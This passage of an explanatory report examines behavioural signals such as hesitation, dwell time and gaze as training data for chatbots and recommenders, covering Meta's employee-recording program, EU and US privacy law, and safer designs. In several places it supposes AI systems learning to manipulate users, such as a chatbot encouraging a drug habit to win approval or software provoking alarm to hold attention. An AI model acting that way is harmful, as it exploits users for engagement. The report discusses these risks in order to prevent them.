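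Meta collected the data to teach AI agents how to operate a computer, not to find out what anyone preferred. Its models still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). An agent can learn to use these by imitating recordings of people at work. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes Meta's assurance that the data was "not used for any other purpose".

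The purpose does not limit what the recordings contain. Employees worried that the program would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared they were training their own replacements. They could not opt out at first, and a petition against the program had more than 1,500 signatures by early June. In response, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures, and the organizers demanded that Meta scrap the program.

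A Meta engineer then discovered that people across the company could read data from the program, including private conversations. According to Stan, performance data and transcriptions were also exposed. Meta paused the program on 22 June to investigate. It called this a suspension, not a cancellation, and indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. Business Standard wrote in September that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on it.

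Collecting mouse and keyboard data to infer preferences would carry the same risks, because the logs would be similar and a promise about their purpose wouldn't stop the wrong people from reading them. Employees are less free to refuse an employer than users are to refuse an app, which matters for people paid to compare chatbot answers.

### Which rules cover which signals

No law discussed here regulates hesitation, dwell time or gaze by name. Whether a rule applies depends on what the data can reveal, what a company does with it, or which part of the body a device measures. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

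| Rule | Response time and dwell time | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, general rules | Yes, if linked to a person | Yes, if linked to a person |
| GDPR, biometric data | Only if used to identify someone | Only if used to identify someone |
| GDPR, health data | Perhaps, if they reveal health | Perhaps, if it reveals health |
| EU rule on reading devices | Yes, if read from the device | Yes, if read from the device |
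| AI Act, emotion recognition | Probably not | Yes, if used to infer emotions |
| AI Act, manipulation | If used to cause serious harm | If used to cause serious harm |
| Illinois biometric law | No | Only if the tracker scans the iris, retina or face geometry |
| US state neural-data laws | No | Mostly not |
| UNESCO recommendation (not binding) | Unclear | Yes, if used to infer mental states |

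### Ordinary, biometric and health data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, so a response time stored under a user's account is personal data. A company needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests don't outweigh. It must also say what it uses the data for and collect no more than it needs.

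Stricter rules apply to biometric data that a company uses to identify people. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that data counts as biometric under the GDPR only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. A headset that recognizes its owner by their eye movements would clearly fall under the stricter rules, but a chatbot that uses the same eye movements to guess which answer the user likes probably would not.

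The general rules on personal data can be enough to stop a company. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority examined Budapest Bank, which was using AI to detect emotions in recorded phone calls. FPF reports that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data but still fined the bank and ordered it to stop analyzing emotions. The authority also stressed that employees are in a weak position to object.

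The stricter rules also cover data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data that reveals such facts indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner, which can show the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a typing log that reveals Parkinson's could be health data. It is unsettled whether the log counts when nobody has looked for the disease. If it does, almost any detailed log of someone's behavior might be health data. Otherwise, a company could keep the log under the weaker rules until someone runs the analysis.

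A separate EU rule, the one behind cookie banners, is in the ePrivacy Directive. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information from it, with exceptions such as when a service the person requested strictly needs it. A script that reads the mouse position or scrolling from the browser would probably need consent. But a chatbot company can also measure response time on its own computers, from when it sends two answers to when it receives a click, and may then not have to read anything extra from the device.

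### The Council's plan for AI training

Some of these rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on data protection is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

The most important change for training signals is a new article in the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it lets companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this basis, but it is legally disputed. A chatbot company could use the new article to defend training on users' response times or dwell times.

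Critics and the trade press disagree about how much protection would remain. KIberblick writes that a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. The campaign group noyb, which has brought many privacy complaints against technology companies, argues in *AI* that the text assumes this weighing will favor the company.

The right to object would also be weaker than in the Commission's proposal, which would have let people object to AI training unconditionally. The Council's text refers instead to the GDPR's existing right, under which a company can sometimes carry on despite an objection. Soares quotes a lawyer from noyb who says that people would have to justify their objections. They would also need to know that a company was using their gaze or hesitation.

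The exception for sensitive data is narrower. Under the Council's text, health data may remain in training data only if it got there incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A company that records gaze on purpose can hardly call the data incidental, so this exception is unlikely to cover gaze logs if they count as health data. If they count as ordinary data, legitimate interest may be a sufficient legal basis.

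The Council also wants to make it easier to share data under a pseudonym. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council kept the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But KIberblick notes that a new article would treat pseudonymized data as non-personal when held by a third party who can't identify the people behind it. Eye and hand movements can identify people on their own, so a buyer who already had recordings of some of the same people under their real names might be able to match them to the pseudonymized data.

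The rule on reading data from users' devices would stay, with a clearer list of exceptions. A website could measure its own audience without consent if it uses the results only for that purpose and they are anonymous and aggregated. This exception would cover the average dwell time on an article, but not a record of each user's dwell times for training a reward model. A company might still argue that personalization is part of a service the user asked for.

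None of this is law yet. According to KIberblick, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. After that, member states would have 24 months to put the changed rule on devices into national law.

### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating gaze as a training signal. It defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to the Commission's guidelines, biometric data doesn't have to identify anyone for this definition to apply. But FPF points out that, under the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, which could restore the identification requirement.

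Under the guidelines, gaze and pupil size are probably biometric data, since they are measurements of a person's body and behavior. The guidelines' examples include typing patterns and body movements, according to the law firm Freshfields. A single response time seems closer to an ordinary log entry, though a profile built from thousands of them would resemble a typing pattern. Dwell time is even less likely to count as biometric data.

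The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, amusement and excitement, so software that infers from someone's gaze that they are satisfied with an answer would be inferring an emotion. Software that infers only that they prefer answer A to answer B is harder to classify. The guidelines call for a broad interpretation and treat attitudes like emotions, which suggests that a strong preference could count. Tiredness does not count, because the Act classes it as a physical state.

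The Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes virtual spaces, and the Dutch data protection authority also includes working from home. A company in the EU could therefore be breaking the law if it pays annotators to compare chatbot answers and uses their webcams to infer how they feel about each one.

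FPF finds it unclear whether the ban also covers intentions, which its text doesn't mention. Freshfields writes that the Commission's guidelines confirm it does. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could decide otherwise. The question would matter for software that tracks an annotator's gaze to predict which answer they are about to choose.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", so providers must manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. A separate duty to tell people they are exposed to emotion recognition took effect in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the amendment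 left most transparency duties in place.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The Act also bans AI that distorts people's behavior through subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. The ban applies only if the technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies whether the system reads gaze, response times or clicks. The developer doesn't have to intend the distortion, so the ban could cover behavior that emerges in training.

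Most of the steering that experiments have tested falls below the threshold for harm. A shopper may not notice that a website waits until they look at the more expensive phone before asking for a decision, but paying a little more for a phone is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that encourages a user's drug habit to win approval is more likely to meet the threshold.

A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation, again only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It would not cover a system that used hesitation to find people who are easy to persuade, unless they were easy to persuade for one of those reasons. The European Commission's case against TikTok's design relies on a different law, the Digital Services Act.

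### Smart glasses

Smart glasses could bring gaze recording into everyday life. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a non-binding position on them in October 2026. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) deals mainly with the people around the wearer, whom the glasses may film without their knowledge. The statement's definition of smart glasses mentions cameras, speakers and microphones but not eye trackers.

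The general principles still apply to gaze. The GDPR doesn't cover a wearer who films for purely personal purposes, but it does cover the company behind the glasses. If the company decides why and how to use the data, it is responsible and can't leave the wearer to inform everyone else. A manufacturer that recorded where wearers look and trained an AI on the recordings would be deciding the purpose itself, and the wearer would be the person whose data needs protection.

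The EDPB also warns that people may act less spontaneously if they think someone could be recording them. If this is right, widespread recording would make their reactions less useful as training signals as well as less private.

### Illinois and the neural-data laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends largely on state law. The unusually strict Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before collecting their biometric identifiers. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Since 2024, they can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method.

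The Illinois law covers a fixed list of identifiers: scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry, fingerprints and voiceprints. The list doesn't include response time, dwell time, mouse movements, typing or gaze. But a webcam gaze tracker usually has to map the face to find the eyes, and a court might regard this as a scan of face geometry. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the law did not cover face measurements that couldn't identify anyone. A company that discarded the face map immediately could argue that the same applies to its measurements. California's privacy law is broader and includes typing rhythms that contain identifying information.

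At least four states have passed laws on neural data, but their definitions mostly leave out the signals discussed here:

| State | What counts as neural data | Consequence for gaze and pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used to identify someone | Covered at most when used for identification |
| California | Measurements of either system, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Probably not covered |
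| Montana | Measurements of either system, but not their physical effects | Excludes pupil dilation and movement |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Probably not covered |

The nervous system controls pupil size and where the eyes point, so in a loose sense an eye tracker measures its activity. Lawmakers had good reason not to use such a broad definition, since every click and every word also starts in the brain. But as a result, these states have special rules for a headband that estimates someone's interest from brain waves, and generally not for a camera that estimates it from their pupils.

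In November 2025, member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology that focuses instead on what companies can infer about a person's mind. It therefore covers brain recordings and also other data, such as eye movements, when someone uses them to infer mental states. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is unclear whether the recommendation covers hesitation that a website records without a sensor. The recommendation isn't binding, so it has practical force only where governments write its principles into law.

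## How could the signals be used with less risk?

The law leaves developers a lot of room, so the risk of using hesitation, dwell time or gaze depends largely on what they use these signals for. The table compares four uses. Its entries on privacy and optimization are judgments based on how each use works, since no experiment has compared all four.

| Use | Benefit | Privacy cost | Exposure to optimization |
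|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting informed annotators' choices | Better estimates of preference strength, though not yet shown for chatbot answers | Low: few people, only while they work | Low: the reward model scores the text alone |
| Flagging comparisons for a second look | May find errors that annotators missed | Lowest: one yes-or-no mark per comparison | Low: an expert's judgment sets the label |
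| Personalizing on the user's own device | Answers that suit one person | Moderate: a detailed log, but the company never receives it | Moderate to high: the software can learn to provoke reactions |
| Rewarding a deployed model directly | Far more data, with no annotators to pay | High: the company logs every user's reactions | High: training favors whatever produces the reaction |

To personalize answers on a device, a server could generate several versions of each answer, and software on the phone could pick one using a record of how the owner read earlier answers. The record would never leave the phone, which would protect the owner's data. But the software could still learn that alarming versions hold the owner's attention, and nobody at the company would see it happen. A safer design would adjust only settings that the owner can see and change, such as the length of answers.

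### A second opinion on a medical answer

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A says this is fine occasionally, with food. Answer B warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers. An annotator who usually spends 60 seconds on pairs of this length spends 150 on this one and then picks A, the more reassuring answer.

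A pipeline that treats hesitation as a weak preference would record a narrow win for A, and the reward model would learn that the dangerous answer is about as good as the safe one, or slightly better. If the pipeline treated hesitation as a flag instead, it would hold the pair back and send it to a pharmacist, who sees both answers in random order but not which one the annotator chose or how long the choice took. The pharmacist picks B, and that judgment becomes the label. If the pharmacist had found the answers equally good, the pair would have gone into the training data as a near-tie.

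If slow comparisons are only flagged for expert review, a mistaken flag wastes some of an expert's time but doesn't distort the reward. The benefit depends on whether annotators hesitate more over flawed answers, which nobody appears to have tested for chatbots. Suppose annotators chose a seriously flawed answer in 100 of 1,000 medical comparisons, and the pipeline flags the slowest fifth of each annotator's comparisons. If half of those 100 are among the 200 flagged, the experts would find 50 flaws, compared with about 20 if they reviewed 200 comparisons picked at random.

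The other 50 flaws stay in the data because the annotators chose quickly. To find some of them, the developer should also send experts a random tenth of the unflagged pairs. In this example, those 80 extra reviews would turn up about five flaws. Comparing the flaw rates (25% of flagged pairs and 6% of unflagged ones) shows whether the flags are worth using. The random reviews need to continue in every round of training because flagging removes the errors that make annotators hesitate, so a chatbot trained on the remaining labels may drift towards errors that look convincing.

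### Annotators who know and can refuse

Recording paid annotators is less intrusive than recording the public, provided the annotators know they are being recorded. Chang and colleagues asked workers for consent and showed them their own webcam picture on the calibration page, so they could see that the camera was on.

Consent means more when people can refuse without penalty. Meta's employees could ask to be exempted from having their computer use recorded, but Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. If annotators had a real right to refuse, those who declined would get the same work at the same pay. This is technically easy, because ResponseRank also accepts comparisons without response times.

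People who need the work may agree to be recorded even if they don't want to be, and people who know they are being timed may change their pace. Refusals can also skew the data towards people who don't mind being recorded. The group of workers may be narrow even before anyone refuses. In Chang and colleagues' study, 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

### Keeping ranks and deleting times

ResponseRank uses only the order of each annotator's response times. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it doesn't need the annotator's identity after it has sorted the comparisons into groups. A developer could go further and rank the times in the annotator's browser, so that the company receives "third fastest of eight" instead of a time in seconds. Ranks hide the general slowness that can reveal a person's age.

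Rankings don't hide which topics slow a person down. If comparisons about debt or miscarriage keep ending up at the bottom of one annotator's rankings, that may reveal something private, as long as the company can tell the rankings come from the same person.

Developers who store timing data need it only while fitting the reward model. If they delete it afterward, a later leak can't expose it. But then they can't refit the model if they find a mistake in how they corrected for reading time, and an outside auditor can't check whether the method treated slow readers unfairly. Deletion also doesn't remove what the reward model has already learned from the data.

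### Stopping to ask again

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those people judged, so a developer can limit how far the chatbot's answers move from them. After a set amount of training, measured for instance by KL divergence, the developer stops, collects judgments of the new answers and refits the reward model before continuing. The developer doesn't know the right limit in advance, and going past it can undo the gains, as in the earlier example of the rare bad answer.

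A limit on how much a model's answers change on average can still allow a large change in rare answers. New judgments also don't help if they contain the same error as the old ones, as a new batch of dwell times would.

The developer therefore also needs regular checks against judgments kept out of training. Annotators could make these judgments by comparing the old and new chatbots' answers with no time limit and a fact-check at hand. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a fall in the new chatbot's win rate from 50% to 45% would be barely distinguishable from chance. A chatbot that harmed only the most susceptible 2% of users could easily pass, because only about eight of the comparisons would involve such users. The check also loses value if the developer keeps choosing whichever version scores best on it, because this selects for high scores on the check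 itself.

### What platforms learned from surveys

Platforms that run recommender systems have tried something similar on a much larger scale, by asking users about individual posts and videos. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Much of its evidence comes from participants' accounts and leaked company documents, so outsiders can't check all of it.

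Platforms lose some of their users' time if they give up engagement signals altogether. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Platforms have therefore mostly added other signals to engagement instead of replacing it. More recently, Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) and *Retentive Relevance*, by Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, reported tests of this approach.

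| Change to the ranking | Effect on content or ratings | Effect on use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Not given | Watch time −0.5% after three weeks, above the comparison group after three months | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers for political content | Views of misinformation −12% | Not given | Cunningham and colleagues |
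| Facebook added predicted dislikes, using signals such as closing a post | "Worth your time" +3.3%, viral inflammatory content −8 to −10% | Not given | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Facebook Reels added predicted answers about interest | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Engagement +5.2% | Meta |
| A video feed added predicted answers about coming back | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.4% | Sessions per user +0.03% | Bakhshi and colleagues |

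YouTube's loss was temporary, and Facebook saw a temporary gain when it removed most of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that tests a change for only two weeks could easily reject one that would help later.

Meta asks a random sample of Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. A small model then learns to predict the answers, using the main system's predictions of likes, watch time and other engagement as inputs. Meta thus uses the answers to train the system to interpret behavior, much as an expert's answers could show which hesitations matter. When Meta's earlier rule inferred from behavior that a video matched someone's interests, it was right 48% of the time. The new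 model was right 63% of the time, which still leaves more than a third of these inferences wrong.

The ratings rose partly because Meta trained the model to predict answers to this kind of question. People can also later regret watching a video that matches their interests.

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model that predicted whether people would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about their interest or whether the video was worth their time made no significant difference. This makes the question about returning attractive to a company, but less useful as a check on engagement, because someone who can't stop scrolling could truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their next-day predictions and 14-day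 test don't establish longer-term value for users.

Survey results are also hard to generalize, and good questions are hard to write. One platform told the workshop that its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their actual answers. Participants also said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales.

Answers to broader questions, about well-being or satisfaction with a platform, rarely show any effect from a change to ranking. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such changes typically move well-being and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, a company would need about 6,300 answers from each of two groups.

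### Controls that few people use

User controls, such as a button for seeing less of something, seem to be a more direct remedy. But on most platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control besides following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold. Platforms have tried techniques such as prompts and more visible buttons.

Defaults have a large effect on which settings people use. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. By analogy, a switch that turns off the recording of dwell time would protect few people if recording were on by default. If recording were off by default, the company would probably get little data, which gives it a commercial reason to leave recording on.

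### Separating impulse from value

Another approach tries to work out from behavior alone which visits people value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that both impulse and real value bring people back to a platform, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner. In their model, a visit raises the rate of later visits by

α₁β₁·e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂·e^(−β₂t)

where t is the time since the visit. The first term is impulse and the second is value. Each α is the average number of further visits triggered directly, and each β is the speed at which the effect fades. Their simulations mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If both α's are 0.25, impulse accounts for 80% of the increase immediately after a visit, 17% after one unit of time and 1% after two. Late returns therefore show which content people valued.

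Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data can separate the effects of impulse and value. In their simulations, recommending by estimated value achieved the highest possible score, while recommending by engagement could lose almost half of that score when impulse and value conflicted even slightly.

The tests of the method used only simulated data, and large amounts of it. Some used about a million visits by a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many, though a platform could pool data from similar people. The method also fails if impulse has equally lasting effects, and the model leaves out long-term addiction.

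In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) use the difference between people's ratings and choices to help separate an item's lasting value (enrichment) from its immediate appeal (temptation). They assume that both affect ratings and choices, but that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it.

Their model also shows why recommending only worthwhile things can fail. Suppose a person's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6:

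| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

If the person would otherwise be scrolling, recommending only the documentary leaves them scrolling, with an enrichment of 1. Recommending the drama raises that to 6. If they would otherwise be studying, the drama draws them away from something worth 9, and the platform should recommend nothing tempting. The platform therefore has to know something about people's alternatives, which may mean asking about their lives outside the app. Anwar and colleagues' method did better than simpler ones on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens, but they didn't test it on a live service.

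### When the purpose changes

A company that starts with a safe use may later find other uses for the same data or software. Suppose it times annotators to weight their choices. A year later, a manager uses the log to find the slowest workers and cut their pay. The product team then notices that the recording software works well and turns it on for users. Each new use takes little extra work because the company has already built the system.

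Feedback can also be used in ways that the people who gave it wouldn't guess. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world". Cunningham and colleagues write that, according to former employees, the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The company could then use answers to a harmless-sounding question to justify showing certain posts to fewer people.

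One way to reduce the risk is to set enforceable limits on how the signals are used. The exposure of Meta's employee data showed that a promise alone isn't enough. A contract can forbid using response times to set pay or judge performance. The company can also store the times where only the training program can read them, delete them automatically on a fixed date, and let an outside auditor inspect a record of every access.

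Another option is to process the data on the annotator's or user's own device, so that the company never holds the raw recordings. A company can reuse a central log without anyone outside knowing, but to collect the recordings from people's devices it would have to change the software, and researchers can sometimes detect what an app sends. The company still controls the updates, though, and most users would install one without checking what it does.

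Flagging slow comparisons gives the company the least data to reuse for other purposes. The annotator's browser can mark the slowest fifth of that person's comparisons without sending the company any times. The same share of every annotator's comparisons is marked, so the marks don't show who works slowly. Gaze recordings are the most open to reuse because they can reveal many other things about the annotator.
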